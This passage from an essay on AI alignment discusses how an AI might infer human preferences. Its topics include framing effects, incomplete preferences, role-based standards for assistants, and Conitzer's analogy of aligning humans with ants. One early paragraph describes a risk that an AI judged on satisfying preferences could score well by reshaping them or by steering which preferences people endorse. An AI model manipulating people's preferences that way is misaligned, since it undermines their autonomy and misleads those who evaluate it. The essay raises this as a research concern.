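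An experiment with office snacks shows how this could happen. Read and van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. If an AI asked a worker whether to trust the choice she made after lunch or the one she made in the late afternoon, her answer might also depend on the time of day.

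Armstrong worries that an AI could influence which preferences people endorse through the questions it chooses. He suggests using only behaviour that the AI can no longer affect, such as what someone did last year. But the AI may still need to ask what they would have endorsed then, which gives it influence again. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through interaction, so an AI judged only on whether it satisfies those preferences could do well by changing them.

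### Leaving some comparisons open

Another response is to allow a model to represent someone as having no preference between two options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* recommends this, so that an AI doesn't mistake forced choices between incomparable options for irrationality. This problem arises when language models are trained, because developers usually make people pick one of two answers without the option to call them incomparable.

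A simple way to represent this is to keep separate scores for the things someone values, and to call one option better only if it is at least as good on every score and better on one. The woman who might emigrate could have these scores:

| Option | Political freedom | Material security |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 8 | 2 |
| Emigrate | 2 | 8 |
| Emigrate with higher pay | 2 | 9 |
| Return home to a worse job | 8 | 1 |

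Emigrating with higher pay is better than emigrating without it, but neither is better or worse than staying. The AI can therefore accept that she values the extra money even though it doesn't determine whether she emigrates.

If the AI considers each step separately, though, it could harm her. It might help her emigrate, since that is no worse than staying, and later help her return to a worse job, since that is no worse than living abroad. She would then be worse off than if she had never left. The AI can prevent this by remembering the options she has given up and refusing to lead her to anything worse than one of them.

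It is harder to know what the AI should do when it can't rank the options but has to act. Always leaving things as they are would favour the status quo in every difficult choice, while picking at random could send the woman to live under a dictatorship. Bernheim and Rangel's rule has the same weakness, and they acknowledge that it may rank very few options when people's choices conflict severely. Leaving the options unranked describes her preferences more accurately, but somebody still has to decide, and where possible it should be her.

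### Judging an AI by its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people build their preferences from values and reasons, and that satisfying preferences should not be an AI's basic aim. In their account, someone first judges her options by separate values, such as freedom and security, then weighs these against each other as far as she can, and finally decides. An AI that learned only her choice would miss her reasons for it, so it might not know what she would want in a new situation.

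They accept that a reward function can be good enough for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another. Ana's commute is one such task. They propose judging an AI that helps someone with her whole life by whether it behaves as a good assistant should. The people affected would negotiate and agree on what that means, and other kinds of AI would have standards suited to their roles.

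This gives the AI something sensible to do when there is no preference to find. A good assistant could find out what the woman fears most about each country and put her in touch with people who have made the move. It wouldn't need to calculate whether she should emigrate, and it could avoid pushing her towards either choice. Similarly, it could explain the brain tumour treatment from several angles and give the patient time to form a view.

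But a role doesn't remove the need to infer what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person it is meant to help. An assistant that thought people were indifferent to cancer could follow every rule of good conduct and still never mention a cure. People also have to agree on the role's standards, and their judgements about those standards can conflict or depend on framing, just as their preferences can. Existing roles offer little guidance about powers that no assistant has had before, such as redesigning a patient's personality.

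### Aligning humans with ants

People may not have preferences about possibilities they can't understand. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* by supposing that ants had somehow got humans to serve them. He imagines the memoirs of humans who serve the ants in different ways, and asks whether the ants could count any of them as a success.

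In one memoir, humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed anteaters on farms and release them next to the colonies. In another, humans identify a fungus that is killing the ants, but they may only take actions that ants would recognise. They may lead infected ants away from the colony but may not make an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In the last, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster.

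Conitzer doubts that the council's question is meaningful, because ants would have to be different from what they are to understand such a journey. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, he thinks it would be following its own view of what is good for ants more than anything the ants want.

De Font-Reaulx's idea of inferring some values from others gives a partial answer. Ants can't understand an antifungal, but they already work hard to keep their colonies alive, so the medicine would serve something they seem to want. Nothing they do suggests that they want to watch distant colonies develop faster. Preferences are therefore much easier to infer when someone can't understand the means to a familiar end than when they can't understand the end itself. A cure for cancer is like the antifungal, since a patient who can't follow the chemistry still knows that she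 wants to live.

The distinction is less useful if the means also has effects that people can't understand. An antifungal might change the ants' lives in ways they have no concepts for, and a superhuman AI's plans might do the same to ours. The AI could correctly infer that people want the familiar result but still have no way to learn from them whether the other effects are acceptable.

Conitzer also considers whether the comparison with ants exaggerates the gap. With enough time and help, people might understand everything important that an AI could tell them, which ants never could. He finds this more plausible than the idea that AI will barely surpass human intelligence, but he isn't confident, since people still don't have a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century.

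Even if some things remain beyond their understanding, people, unlike ants, can say how they want others to decide for them. A patient with no view about a treatment may still have a firm view about who should choose it, and she can name her sister as the decision-maker on a form.
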